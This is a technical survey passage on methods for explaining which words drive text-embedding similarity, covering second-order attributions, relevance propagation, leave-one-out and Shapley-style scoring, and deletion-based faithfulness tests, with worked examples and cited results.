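First-order methods, which give each word one score, can show which words of a query support its similarity to a given document, but not which words matched each other, such as "coffee" in one text and "espresso" in the other. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods are not enough for similarity models because the models' predictions depend on interactions between two inputs.

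Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients to such pairs. A Siamese encoder applies the same model to both texts. Let $e(a)$ and $e(b)$ be their embeddings, let $f(a, b) = e(a) \cdot e(b)$, and let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be baseline inputs. The derivation starts from a difference of differences, which factors into two parts:

$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b) = \big(e(a) - e(r_a)\big) \cdot \big(e(b) - e(r_b)\big)$$

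Each bracket is the change in an embedding along a path from its baseline. We can write it as a sum of one vector per token, using an integrated Jacobian, which is the token's Jacobian averaged along the path:

$$e(a) - e(r_a) = \sum_k c_k, \qquad c_k = \left( \int_0^1 J_k(\alpha)\, d\alpha \right) (a_k - r_{a,k})$$

If $c'_l$ are the corresponding vectors for text $b$, multiplying out the brackets gives a token-by-token matrix:

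$$A_{kl} = c_k \cdot c'_l$$

Each entry is the signed contribution of one pair of tokens. The entries add up exactly to the similarity only if the three terms that contain a baseline are zero. Möller and colleagues make them zero by subtracting the embedding of a sequence of padding tokens from every embedding and replacing the cosine with the dot product. The modified model then needs fine-tuning. Their best model, a sentence encoder based on MPNet, had a rank correlation with human similarity ratings (times 100) of 85.9, compared with 87.6 for the unmodified version fine-tuned in the usual way.

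The vectors $c_k$ are useful even without a second text. They add up to the difference between the text's embedding and the baseline's, so a user can add the vectors of "ai", "##lm" and "##ents" and use the length of the result as a score for "ailments". Computing them doesn't require full Jacobians, because forward-mode differentiation gives each $J_k(\alpha)(a_k - r_{a,k})$ directly. With 50 steps, this takes 350 passes for the seven tokens of "her ailments vanished", while building the full Jacobians for a 768-number embedding takes 38,400 backward passes.

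In the experiments, accurate attributions to the input words were hard to compute. In the MPNet model, attributions to the token vectors of layer 9 were off by only 0.005 on average with 50 steps. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps for an error of 0.002, and errors for earlier layers had not started to converge after 2,500. A RoBERTa model of the same depth had an error of only 0.01 at the input. Most of the findings for the MPNet model therefore concern vectors deep inside it, where an entry for "coffee" refers to a vector that already contains information from its context.

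At those layers, matches raised the similarity and mismatches lowered it. In layer 11, 38% of the entries were negative, and in one example the word "poorly" lowered the similarity. Comparing the final token vectors directly, as some search tools do, would hide this, because 95% of the entries in that comparison were positive. The model relied most on nouns and verbs. For that analysis, Möller and colleagues averaged token scores within each word, so the word scores no longer add up to the similarity. The top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, so a short list of the strongest pairs can be badly misleading for a single prediction. They needed at least 78% of the pairs to bring that deviation below 5%.

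They call the attributions provably correct because they sum exactly to the total. The proof covers only that total, and how it is divided among the attributions still depends on the padding baseline and the straight path. Opitz and colleagues are more cautious and advise treating each method as a separate piece of evidence, not the one true explanation.

The same group later dropped the fine-tuning in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024), which applies the derivation to any pair of differentiable encoders and assumes that the baseline terms are close to zero. They found that CLIP models, which embed captions and images in the same space, match phrases to image regions, though how well varied greatly between kinds of object. The assumption may not hold when both inputs are texts. If both have the same padding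 baseline and the model compares embeddings by cosine, $f(r_a, r_b)$ is the similarity of a vector to itself, which is 1. With a similarity of 0.8 between the texts and 0.3 between each text and the baseline, the entries would add up to $0.8 - 0.3 - 0.3 + 1 = 1.2$ instead of 0.8.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation changes the backward pass itself. It starts with the value of the target and hands it back layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed:

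$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{q_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} q_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

Here $q_{jk}$ is the contribution of unit $j$ to unit $k$ in the layer above. In a transformer, ordinary gradients don't preserve total relevance through attention and normalisation. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) treats the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. For the activation function, it divides relevance in proportion to the computed activations. These rules closely resemble those of DecompX and, like them, leave out any effect a word has by redirecting attention between other words.

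For pairs of texts, BiLRP runs the procedure once per embedding dimension for each text and multiplies the results, much as integrated Jacobians do. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced BiLRP, mainly for images. Vasileiou and Eberle tested it on a BERT model they had trained to count matching nouns in two sentences, so they knew which token pairs should matter. The average cosine similarity between the scores and the correct pairs was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for simple products of the token vectors, and 0.62 for a second-order version of gradient times input.

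They also added tokens to an input in order of relevance and measured the Euclidean distance between its final embedding and the full sentence's. BiLRP's order reduced the distance fastest across their models and datasets. Explaining one pair took about two minutes on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory.

In mean-pooled BERT without fine-tuning, the token pair that contributed most to similarity was [SEP] with [SEP]. A mean-pooled embedding includes the [SEP] vector, so two texts can have similar embeddings partly because both contain that token. The effect was much weaker in a model fine-tuned for similarity.

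### Gradient-weighted attention

Gradients can also correct attention weights. The product

$$\alpha_{ij}^h\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_{ij}^h}$$

estimates how much the target would fall if one weight dropped to zero. As Moeller and colleagues note, researchers developed versions for transformers from Grad-CAM, a method for image classifiers. A common version sets negative products to zero, averages over heads and combines the layers as rollout does. Large but idle weights on [SEP] then count for little, and the scores depend on the chosen class or second text.

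One backward pass gives the gradients for all heads and layers, so the method takes little compute, and it did better than raw attention in Chen and colleagues' media-bias test. But setting negative products to zero discards words that lower the target, and each product treats an attention weight as if it could change alone, although softmax makes the weights in a row sum to 1. The target also needs a nonzero gradient. If the target is an embedding's cosine similarity to itself, the gradient is zero, so every product is zero however large the attention weights are.

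## Measuring a word's effect by removing or replacing it

A gradient estimates how the final embedding would respond to a small change in a token's vector. A more direct test is to remove the word from the text, run the encoder again and measure how far the embedding moves. This distance is the word's leave-one-out score. Computing it doesn't require access to the model's parameters, so it also works on embedding models available only as a web service.

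### The procedure and its cost

1. Encode the original text and keep its embedding $s$.
2. Choose a word $w$ and remove or replace all its pieces together.
3. Encode the altered text with the same pooling to get $s_{\setminus w}$.
4. Record the distance between the two embeddings, usually the cosine distance.
5. Restore the word and repeat with the next one.

The score is

$$r_w = 1 - \cos(s, s_{\setminus w})$$

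For a class score or the similarity to a second text, record the signed fall in the target instead.

A text of $N$ words takes $N + 1$ forward passes, so "her ailments vanished" takes four and a 300-word article takes 301. The altered texts don't depend on each other, so the model can process them in batches. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, consider this amount of computation reasonable for checking a model before deployment but possibly too much for explaining every prediction in a live system.

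The cosine distance to the original embedding has zero gradient at the original text, but this isn't a problem here because removing a word is a large change. The distance grows roughly with the square of how far the embedding moves, so a word that moves it twice as far scores about four times as high.

A word may also add a lot of information even if removing or replacing it moves the embedding only a small distance. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compared embeddings of the same sentence made from averaged token vectors, the [CLS] vector or a random token's vector. The cosine similarity between them did not predict how well they performed on linguistic tasks. According to the paper, this is because weighted combinations of dimensions hold the linguistic information, while cosine similarity treats all dimensions alike. A classifier could therefore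 depend on a direction that hardly affects the cosine similarity.

### What to put in the word's place

Every way of removing a word also changes something else.

| Replacement | Length and positions | Grammar | Familiarity to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | Shorter text, later words move forward | Often broken | Ordinary tokens in an odd sentence |
| [MASK] for each piece | Unchanged | Leaves a gap to fill | Common in BERT's pretraining, usually absent from fine-tuning |
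| [UNK], the unknown-word token, for each piece | Unchanged | Leaves a gap | Rare, because WordPiece splits most unknown words into pieces |
| Padding token for each piece | Unchanged | Leaves a gap | Rare in the middle of a text |
| Hiding the positions from attention | Unchanged | Leaves a gap | No odd token, but missing positions |
| A likely word | Can change if the new word has more or fewer pieces | Mostly intact | Familiar, but brings new content |

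Deleting "ailments" leaves "her vanished", which is ungrammatical, and moves "vanished" three positions earlier. Replacing the word with three mask tokens keeps "vanished" in place but shows the model that the missing word had three pieces. A single mask token hides the number of pieces but shortens the text by two tokens. Hiding the word's positions from attention makes the softmax redistribute their weight among the remaining tokens. Value Zeroing avoids this by keeping the original attention weights.

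Deleting an early word also disturbs more of the text than deleting a late one, because every later word changes position. If the text exceeds the model's length limit, deleting a word lets another one in at the end. Both effects are hard to separate from a real preference for the beginning of a text. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) found such a preference in several embedding models. The median similarity to the original embedding was 10.6% lower after removing the first half of a document's sentences than after removing the second half.

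Inserting irrelevant text also changed the embedding more at the start of a document than at the end. When the insertion was a fifth as long as the document, the average similarity to the original embedding in models with rotary position embeddings was 0.819 for insertions at the start and 0.968 for those at the end. For models with ALiBi, which adjusts attention according to the distance between tokens, the figures were 0.981 and 0.999. Earlier sentences still had more influence after Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences, so the cause isn't just that writers put important things first. If an encoder gives more weight to openings, a high score for an early word is accurate, but it may reflect the word's position rather than its meaning.

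Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing tokens. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base with ten random seeds on each of two classification tasks, then removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with each method. They took higher accuracy as a sign that the altered inputs were more like the data the model was trained on. Hiding positions from attention and replacing tokens with [MASK] gave the highest accuracy, and the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.5 percentage points. Accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with hiding positions, and up to 10.5 points lower with setting a token's input vector to zero than with [MASK].

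The fifth method, filling gaps with words that a language model assigns high probability, often gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method's. Low accuracy is weaker evidence here that the input was unfamiliar, because new words can change the correct label. For example, a review with "dull" in place of "funny" still reads naturally, and a classifier can be correct to label it negative. The experiment also removed at least a fifth of the tokens, whereas leave-one-out removes a single word.

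The good result for [MASK] is still informative, because Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) had left it out of their comparison in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, on the grounds that a fine-tuned classifier has never been trained on it. BERT's pretraining relied on [MASK], and that may be enough to make the token less disruptive than the alternatives.

### Direct and indirect change under mean pooling

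Removing a word from a text changes the text's mean-pooled embedding in two ways. The direct effect is that the word's own vectors leave the average. There is also an indirect effect, because the other tokens can no longer attend to the word and their vectors change as a result.

Let the word have $m$ of the text's $n$ tokens, let $x_i$ be the last-layer vectors before deletion, and let $x'_i$ be the vectors of the remaining tokens afterwards. Write $s^{\circ}$ for the average of the remaining tokens' old vectors. Then

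$$s_{\setminus w} - s = \underbrace{(s^{\circ} - s)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{(s_{\setminus w} - s^{\circ})}_{\text{indirect}}$$

$$s^{\circ} - s = \frac{m}{n - m}\,(s - \bar{x}_w), \qquad s_{\setminus w} - s^{\circ} = \frac{1}{n - m} \sum_{i \notin w} (x'_i - x_i)$$

where $\bar{x}_w$ is the average of the word's own vectors. The direct part is large if those vectors lie far from the text's average or if the word has many pieces. It is zero if $\bar{x}_w$ equals $s$, however much the word means.

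Suppose a text has three one-token words with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), so that $s = (1, 1)$. We delete the third word.

| After deletion | New embedding | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other vectors stay the same | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Second vector becomes (0, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.1) | 1.03 | 0.17 |

In the first row only the direct part is present. The embedding halves in length but keeps its direction, so the cosine distance is zero. In the second row the indirect part, (0, −0.4), turns the embedding, which produces the whole cosine distance. The two parts add as vectors but their cosine distances don't, so it makes no sense to divide a cosine distance into direct and indirect shares.

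A user can measure the direct part of a word's effect without another forward pass by leaving the word's vectors out of the average. This differs from measuring the effect of deleting the word from the sentence, because the omitted vectors contain information from the other words and the remaining vectors still contain information from the omitted word. With a [CLS] embedding, the effect has no direct part because the [CLS] token is never removed.

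With masking, the mask tokens keep their places in the average, so the direct part of the effect becomes the difference between their vectors and the word's old ones, divided by $n$. Because BERT was trained to predict masked words from context, a mask token's vector may be close to that of the word it replaced, and the score then understates the word's effect. Leaving the masked positions out of the average avoids this. Hiding a word from attention often excludes its positions automatically, because pooling code usually skips hidden positions.

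Researchers can study the indirect part token by token with perturbed masking, which *Ditto* (2023) describes as a two-stage procedure applied to each pair of tokens. The procedure measures how much one token affects the model's prediction of the other.

### From erased words to shifted embeddings

An early version of the method for neural language models comes from Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased words from film-review sentences and measured the effect on three recurrent sentiment classifiers. Let $S$ be the negative log-probability of the correct label and $S_{\setminus w}$ its value without the word. The scores they report match

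$$I(w) = \frac{S_{\setminus w}}{S} - 1$$

averaged over the sentences that contain the word. (The formula they print has the opposite sign.) In the classifier that read the text in both directions, "masterpiece" scored 104, "sweetest" 47 and "dreadful" 44. In the simplest of the three, the top score was 8.3.

Dividing by $S$ inflates scores when the model was confident. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.90, the score is 9.5. If the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.40, a slightly larger drop, the score is only 0.3. Part of the gap between the classifiers may therefore reflect differences in confidence rather than reliance on sentiment words.

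A negative score means the classifier does better without the word. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Li and colleagues used such cases to find what the classifier repeatedly misreads, including praise inside a concession and sentiment words that describe a film's plot. A distance between embeddings can't reveal these mistakes because it is never negative.

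Yao, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *How do Words Contribute to Sentence Semantics?*, applied the idea to sentence embeddings. They masked each word, measured the cosine distance between the old and new embeddings, and rescaled the distances to add up to 1. When a word was split into several pieces, they masked one piece at a time and added the results. This probably understates the importance of split words, because BERT can often guess the masked piece from the others, such as "##lm" in "ailments" from "ai" and "##ents".

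To evaluate the scores, they used sentences that people had shortened, and treated the words that survived as the important ones. If the surviving words make up a share $q$ of the sentence and receive a share $p$ of the total score, their measure simplifies to

$$\frac{p - q}{1 - q}$$

The measure is 0 when every word has the same score and 1 when only the surviving words have nonzero scores. If 40% of the words survive and receive 60% of the total score, the measure is 0.33. In 100 comparisons between two sets of scores for the same sentence, it agreed with human experts 87 times.

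| Encoder | Average over three datasets |
|---|---|
| BERT without fine-tuning | 1.0% |
| SimCSE, unsupervised | 13.0% |
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 15.9% |
| Sentence-BERT trained on inference data | 17.2% |
| Yao and colleagues' model | 33.6% |
| MPNet trained on 1.17 billion sentence pairs | 48.0% |

Yao and colleagues trained their own model on 9.8 million sentence pairs joined by words such as "but" to predict how two sentences relate, for example as a contrast or a result. The model trained on inference data sometimes put too much weight on numbers and dates, and they suspect this is because annotators had often created contradictions by changing only the numbers or dates.

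Every row uses the same masking procedure, so the table compares encoders rather than attribution methods. BERT's 1.0% is consistent with the poor quality of its [CLS] vector before fine-tuning. The test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) measured how masking words shifts the embeddings of ordinary texts and of texts altered to fool a classifier. They ranked each text's words by gradients, attention rollout or a combination of attention and gradients, then masked the top 20 one at a time and measured the cosine distance between the mean-pooled embeddings before and after masking. Across RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers, three datasets and three kinds of attack, the average distance for gradient-ranked words was 0.014 in ordinary texts and 0.028 in altered ones. These distances correspond to sideways shifts of about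 17% and 24% of the embedding's length, so the embedding moved about 1.4 times as far in altered texts, although the cosine distance doubled.

When Tuck and Verma chose words at random, the averages were almost the same, 0.013 and 0.026. The size of the shift therefore reflects something about the text as a whole, but it hardly separates words that matter to the classifier from other words. One reason may be that 20 words are a large share of a short news item, so the random and ranked selections overlap. Another may be that the gradients measured importance to the class, while the distances measured change in the embedding.

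Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, kept each change as small as possible by swapping a single token for its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary by cosine similarity. They used a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews. Over 500 reviews, the swaps that caused the smallest shifts mostly involved punctuation and numbers, under all three distance measures. Rarer tokens caused larger shifts.

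However, Conti and colleagues measured these shifts in the input vectors, before the first layer. A shift there mainly reflects how far a token lies from its nearest neighbour. Rare tokens tend to have no close neighbour, so their larger shifts don't show that the final embedding depends more on them. When Conti and colleagues followed the five least disruptive swaps per review through the network, the average shift grew from layer to layer until the last, where it fell. A word's rank at the input may therefore differ from its rank at the output.

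### When two words do the same job

In the search query "cheap budget flights", deleting either "cheap" or "budget" hardly changes the embedding because the other word is still there. If the similarity to the original embedding is 0.98 after either deletion and 0.60 after both, each word has a leave-one-out score of only 0.02, although deleting both lowers the similarity by 0.40. The same happens when a long text repeats a word.

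Ghasvarianjahromi, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Search and Retrieval Under Token Erasure*, send search queries over an unreliable connection that loses some tokens. They score each token by the cosine distance between the query's embeddings with and without it, and send more copies of tokens with high scores. Their formula adds up the scores of the tokens that arrive, and it can leave out tokens with negligible scores. With "cheap budget flights", it could drop both "cheap" and "budget", because deleting either one alone may barely change the embedding. The search would then return flights at any price.

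The simplest remedy is to delete pairs of words as well. The pair's effect minus the two single effects, $0.40 - 0.02 - 0.02 = 0.36$, is the part that the single scores leave out. A 20-word text has 190 pairs, so the total rises from 21 forward passes to 211. Deleting pairs doesn't help if three words repeat the same idea.

Shapley values consider every combination. Let $v(T)$ be the value of the target when only the words in $T$ are present. The score of word $w$ is

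$$\phi_w = \sum_{T \not\ni w} \frac{|T|!\,(N - |T| - 1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{w\}) - v(T)\big]$$

which averages what the word adds over all orders in which the words could join. With "flights" always present and similarity to the original embedding as the target, "cheap" adds 0.38 if it comes before "budget" and 0.02 if it comes after. Its Shapley value is 0.20, and so is that of "budget". Together they make up the missing 0.40.

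The exact calculation needs $2^N$ forward passes for N words, over a million for 20 words, so SHAP has to sample. It can draw random word orders and add the words one at a time. Fifty orders of 20 words take about 950 passes, since all orders share the empty text and the full one. The user also has to decide what counts as an empty text, for example [CLS] and [SEP] alone or a row of mask tokens, and every score depends on that choice.

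LIME removes random sets of words and fits a linear model that predicts the target from which words are present. A word's coefficient is its score. LIME gives more weight to samples close to the original text, and this weighting affects how it treats redundancy. Suppose each missing word multiplies a sample's weight by $\omega$. In the two-word example, the coefficient of "cheap" is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + \omega} \times 0.02 + \frac{\omega}{1 + \omega} \times 0.38$$

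With equal weights ($\omega = 1$), this is 0.20, the same as the Shapley value. With $\omega = 0.25$, it is about 0.09, and as $\omega$ approaches zero, it falls toward the leave-one-out score of 0.02. The weighting used in LIME therefore affects how much credit redundant words get.

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) used 1,000 LIME samples per text, but LIME can still be less stable than leave-one-out. Zhang and colleagues made small edits to texts, such as adding typos, deleting words or substituting synonyms, and checked whether the top-scoring word changed. In 180 BERT cases, it changed 74% of the time with LIME and 59% with leave-one-out.

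Their main experiment used only leave-one-out. The top word changed in 47.5% of cases for BERT and 46.5% for RoBERTa, and these rates were almost the same when the predicted class stayed the same. For the two encoders, deleting words changed the top word 83% of the time, while synonyms and paraphrases changed it only about 3% of the time. The deletion figure may be inflated because the edit can delete the top word itself, and because the printed formula compares positions, which shift when a word is removed. But the same deletions changed the top word only 20% of the time in larger text-generating models, so the measure alone doesn't explain the encoders' result.

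Another way to handle redundancy is to look for a set of words that is enough to preserve the prediction on its own. Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023), in *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, trained a small network to mask as many words as possible without changing a model's prediction. They took scores from a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and tested them on a separate model that detects paraphrases. Removing the lowest-scored 30% of tokens lowered the paraphrase model's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 15.1 points for random removal. Once trained, the network can score a new text without a search. But for "cheap budget flights" it could keep "cheap" and mask "budget", making "budget" look unimportant even though both words are equally useful.

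### When the score measures surprise

Kim and colleagues use the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" to show how an unnatural input can distort a score. A classifier gives the sentence a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability to 0.890, so the comma seems to matter. Replacing it with "a" lowers the probability only to 0.977.

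Hase and colleagues argue that the cause of the drop is clear for a given trained model, since only the input changed, and so they reject a common description of this problem. Their concern is what determines the model's response to the changed input. Suppose we train a BERT classifier to judge the sentiment of single words, then explain its predictions by replacing each word with [MASK]. Every score compares the prediction for the word with the prediction for [MASK] alone, an input that never appeared in the training data. The prediction for [MASK] therefore depends on things like the random seed, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect. The same applies to an embedding model fine-tuned without mask tokens.

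It is less clear how serious this is when only one word is removed. Pham and colleagues deleted one token at a time from the inputs of BERT classifiers on three tasks. They compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss on LIME's samples, which lack about half of the tokens.

| Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
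| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced using BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| LIME samples, many tokens deleted | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

They conclude that deleting a single word changes the input too little to require a more natural replacement. This is only partly reassuring for embeddings, because an embedding can move a long way without changing the predicted class, and accuracy changes only when the predicted class does. The last row gives a clearer reason for caution. Shapley values and LIME deal with redundancy by removing many words at once, which makes the inputs much less natural. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to replace the words LIME removes, the scores did slightly better on tests that retrain the classifier without the top-scoring words, but they did not agree better with human highlights.

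### When the replacement puts the word back

Kim and colleagues' solution, input marginalisation, replaces a word with many alternatives and weights each by its probability. BERT's prediction for a mask token in that position supplies the probabilities. For an embedding, a score of this kind is

$$r_w = \sum_{v} p(v \mid \text{rest of the text})\; d(s, s_{w \to v})$$

where $s_{w \to v}$ is the embedding with $v$ in place of $w$, and $d$ is the cosine distance. Trying the whole vocabulary would take about 30,000 passes per token, so Kim and colleagues skip words with a probability below 0.00001. Pham and colleagues found that the ten likeliest tokens were enough to reach the same conclusions. For a text of 20 one-token words that means about 220 passes. A word in three pieces is harder, since ten options for each piece make 1,000 combinations.

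The weakness of this method is that the alternatives include the original word, whose distance is zero. If BERT predicts the original with probability $p_w$, the other terms share only $1 - p_w$. No cosine distance exceeds 2, so

$$r_w \le 2\,(1 - p_w)$$

In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so the word's score can't exceed 0.0006, however the encoder uses it. When Pham and colleagues measured effects on class scores, "hot", "air" and "balloons" also scored near zero, even after the researchers replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random numbers. The problem is common, because BERT predicted the missing word correctly in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the dataset.

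The low score reflects how little information "hot" adds when BERT can predict it from the rest of the sentence. An encoder may still rely on "hot" and ignore the clues that make it predictable. Kim and colleagues report as an advantage that sentiment-neutral words averaged only 0.053 with their method, compared with 0.175 for padding tokens. But their method tends to give smaller scores overall, so the lower average alone doesn't show that it separates neutral words from important ones. In Pham and colleagues' tests on three datasets, plain deletion matched human highlights better, with F1 scores of 0.53 against 0.52 on film reviews and 0.23 against 0.09 on reading comprehension.

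Leaving the original word out of the alternatives doesn't solve the problem. The next candidate after "hot" is "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001, and "compressed air balloons" is the kind of unnatural text the method was meant to avoid. Replacing the whole phrase "hot air balloons" works better because none of its words remain to reveal the others. Pham and colleagues likewise suggest the method may be more useful for phrases than for words.

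The remaining option is to train the model on texts with missing words. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with random tokens removed. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between deletion, [MASK] and the other replacements they tried almost disappeared.

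This training may bring back the problem with predictable words, though. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a model trained with randomly missing inputs can learn to approximate the average prediction over likely values of the missing inputs. A model that did this perfectly would respond to "[MASK] air balloons" almost as it does to "hot air balloons", and "hot" would again score close to zero. The scores also describe the retrained model, so they explain an existing search system only if its owner switches to that model and re-encodes every stored document.

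## Testing whether the scores are faithful

Every method described so far ranks the words in "her ailments vanished", but the ranking alone doesn't show whether it reflects the encoder's computation. Researchers can't check it against a list of the words BERT really relied on because, as Zhou and Shah (2022) note in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, that list is what an explanation is supposed to supply. Instead, they test for consequences that faithful scores should have. For example, removing a word ranked as important should change the output, and a model that has learned nothing should produce different scores from a trained one.

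### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes words in order of their scores and tracks how fast the target changes. The usual target is a class probability. An embedding has no class, but its similarity to the original embedding can serve instead:

1. Encode the full text to get $s$, and rank the words with the method under test.
2. Remove the highest-scoring word with all its pieces, encode the rest, and record the cosine similarity to $s$.
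3. Remove the next word as well, and continue until only the special tokens remain.
4. Average the similarities. Lower is better, because the embedding then moved early.

Here are invented results for two rankings of the example sentence:

| Ranking | One word removed | Two removed | Three removed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ailments, vanished, her | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| her, vanished, ailments | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

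The first ranking is better. Both curves end at 0.50 because the same input, [CLS] and [SEP], is left at the end of each.

An insertion test starts from the special tokens and adds words, highest score first, so a higher mean is better. It produces the same inputs as a deletion test that removes the lowest-scoring words first, but in reverse order, so the table already contains the results. With the first ranking, "ailments" alone gives 0.75, which is the table's value after removing "her" and "vanished". Adding "vanished" gives 0.95 and then adding "her" gives 1, for a mean of 0.90. The second ranking gives 0.60, 0.80 and 1, for a mean of 0.80.

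Comprehensiveness and sufficiency summarise the two curves. Let $f$ be the target, $x$ the text with $N$ words, $x^{-l}$ the text without its $l$ highest-scoring words and $x^{+l}$ the text with only those words. Zhou and Shah define

$$\text{comp} = \frac{1}{N+1} \sum_{l=0}^{N} \big[f(x) - f(x^{-l})\big], \qquad \text{suff} = \frac{1}{N+1} \sum_{l=0}^{N} \big[f(x) - f(x^{+l})\big]$$

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency suggest that a ranking is faithful. With similarity to $s$ as the target, $f(x) = 1$. The first ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.275 and a sufficiency of 0.20, while the second has a comprehensiveness of 0.20 and a sufficiency of 0.275. For long texts, Hase and colleagues average over a few fixed shares of the tokens instead of every word, keeping between 5% and 50% of the tokens when they measure sufficiency.

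On average, a random ranking should score the same on both measures, because reversing a random order gives another random order. This provides a baseline even when a paper doesn't report one. If removing a method's lowest-scoring words has as much effect as removing its highest-scoring ones, the method ranks words no better than chance.

These tests use only the order of the scores, so they can't show whether a word with twice the score matters twice as much. To test signed scores, a user can track the similarity to a second text instead of to $s$. Comparing methods on one encoder at a time is safest, because some encoders give high similarities even to unrelated texts, so their curves fall less. As with leave-one-out scores, part of any drop may come from the unnatural input.

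### Leave-one-out scores and circular tests

The first step of a deletion test and a leave-one-out score both measure the change from removing one word. If both use the same replacement, the similarity after removing word $w$ is $1 - r_w$, so removing the word with the highest leave-one-out score gives the lowest first point on the curve that any method can reach.

Zhou and Shah prove this for two measures used with classifiers. One asks whether removing the top word changes the predicted class, and the other correlates each word's score with the effect of removing it alone. They also tested six ways of ranking words, plus a random order, on a RoBERTa classifier of film-review sentences with an average length of 19 words:

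| Method | Class changes after removing the top word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 10.5% | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Integrated Gradients | 16.9% | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 26.4% | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Beam search | 25.0% | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| Random order | 3.4% | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Leave-one-out necessarily ranks first in the first column, but it falls behind LIME and SHAP over the whole curve, probably because of redundant words. In Zhou and Shah's example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", removing any one adjective leaves two others that are also positive.

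Zhou and Shah's own method, the beam search, builds a ranking word by word, keeping the 100 partial rankings with the largest gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They argue that if those measures define a good explanation, there is no reason to use another method. The search took 4.4 seconds per text, slightly less than LIME. A simple version for embeddings would drop the word whose removal lowers the similarity most at each step. This would take 210 forward passes for 20 words.

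A ranking tuned to a test may do well only on that test. Zhou and Shah checked for this using other measures. Changing the predicted class required removing 25.2% of the words on average with their ranking, compared with 28.1% with LIME's. But this measure also removes words in order, so it closely resembles the one they optimised. When they trained models to rely on known words, the search found single added words perfectly but had no consistent advantage over LIME on harder cases.

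Their experiment also shows why every comparison should include a random ranking. Another measure tests whether the class probability rises steadily as words are added from least to most important. The random order scored best on this measure, probably because a good ranking concentrates the rise in a few steps and leaves mostly noise in the others.

### Contrast-CAT and the attention baselines

A recent comparison that includes raw attention and rollout comes from Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, who tested their own method against eleven others. Contrast-CAT compares a text with reference texts to which the classifier gives almost no chance of belonging to the predicted class. With $x_k^{(\ell)}$ for token $k$'s vector after layer $\ell$ and $\rho_k^{(\ell)}$ for the reference text's vector at the same position, the score is

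$$r_k = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar{\alpha}_k^{(\ell)}\; \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_k^{(\ell)}} \cdot \big(x_k^{(\ell)} - \rho_k^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_k^{(\ell)}$ is the token's average attention weight in that layer. Using 30 references gives 30 sets of scores. Han and colleagues run a deletion test on each set, discard those that don't clearly beat the average, and average the rest.

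They then compared the methods by removing between 10% and 90% of the tokens, plotting the fall in the predicted class's probability, and measuring the area under the curve. The table shows their results for BERT-base, averaged over four datasets of product, business and film reviews. TIS, the strongest competitor on average, hides selected groups of tokens and measures the change in output.

| Method | Highest scores removed first (higher is better) | Lowest scores removed first (lower is better) |
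|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.389 | 0.158 |
| Rollout | 0.319 | 0.199 |
| Attention × its gradient | 0.071 | 0.689 |
| TIS | 0.534 | 0.143 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.696 | 0.075 |

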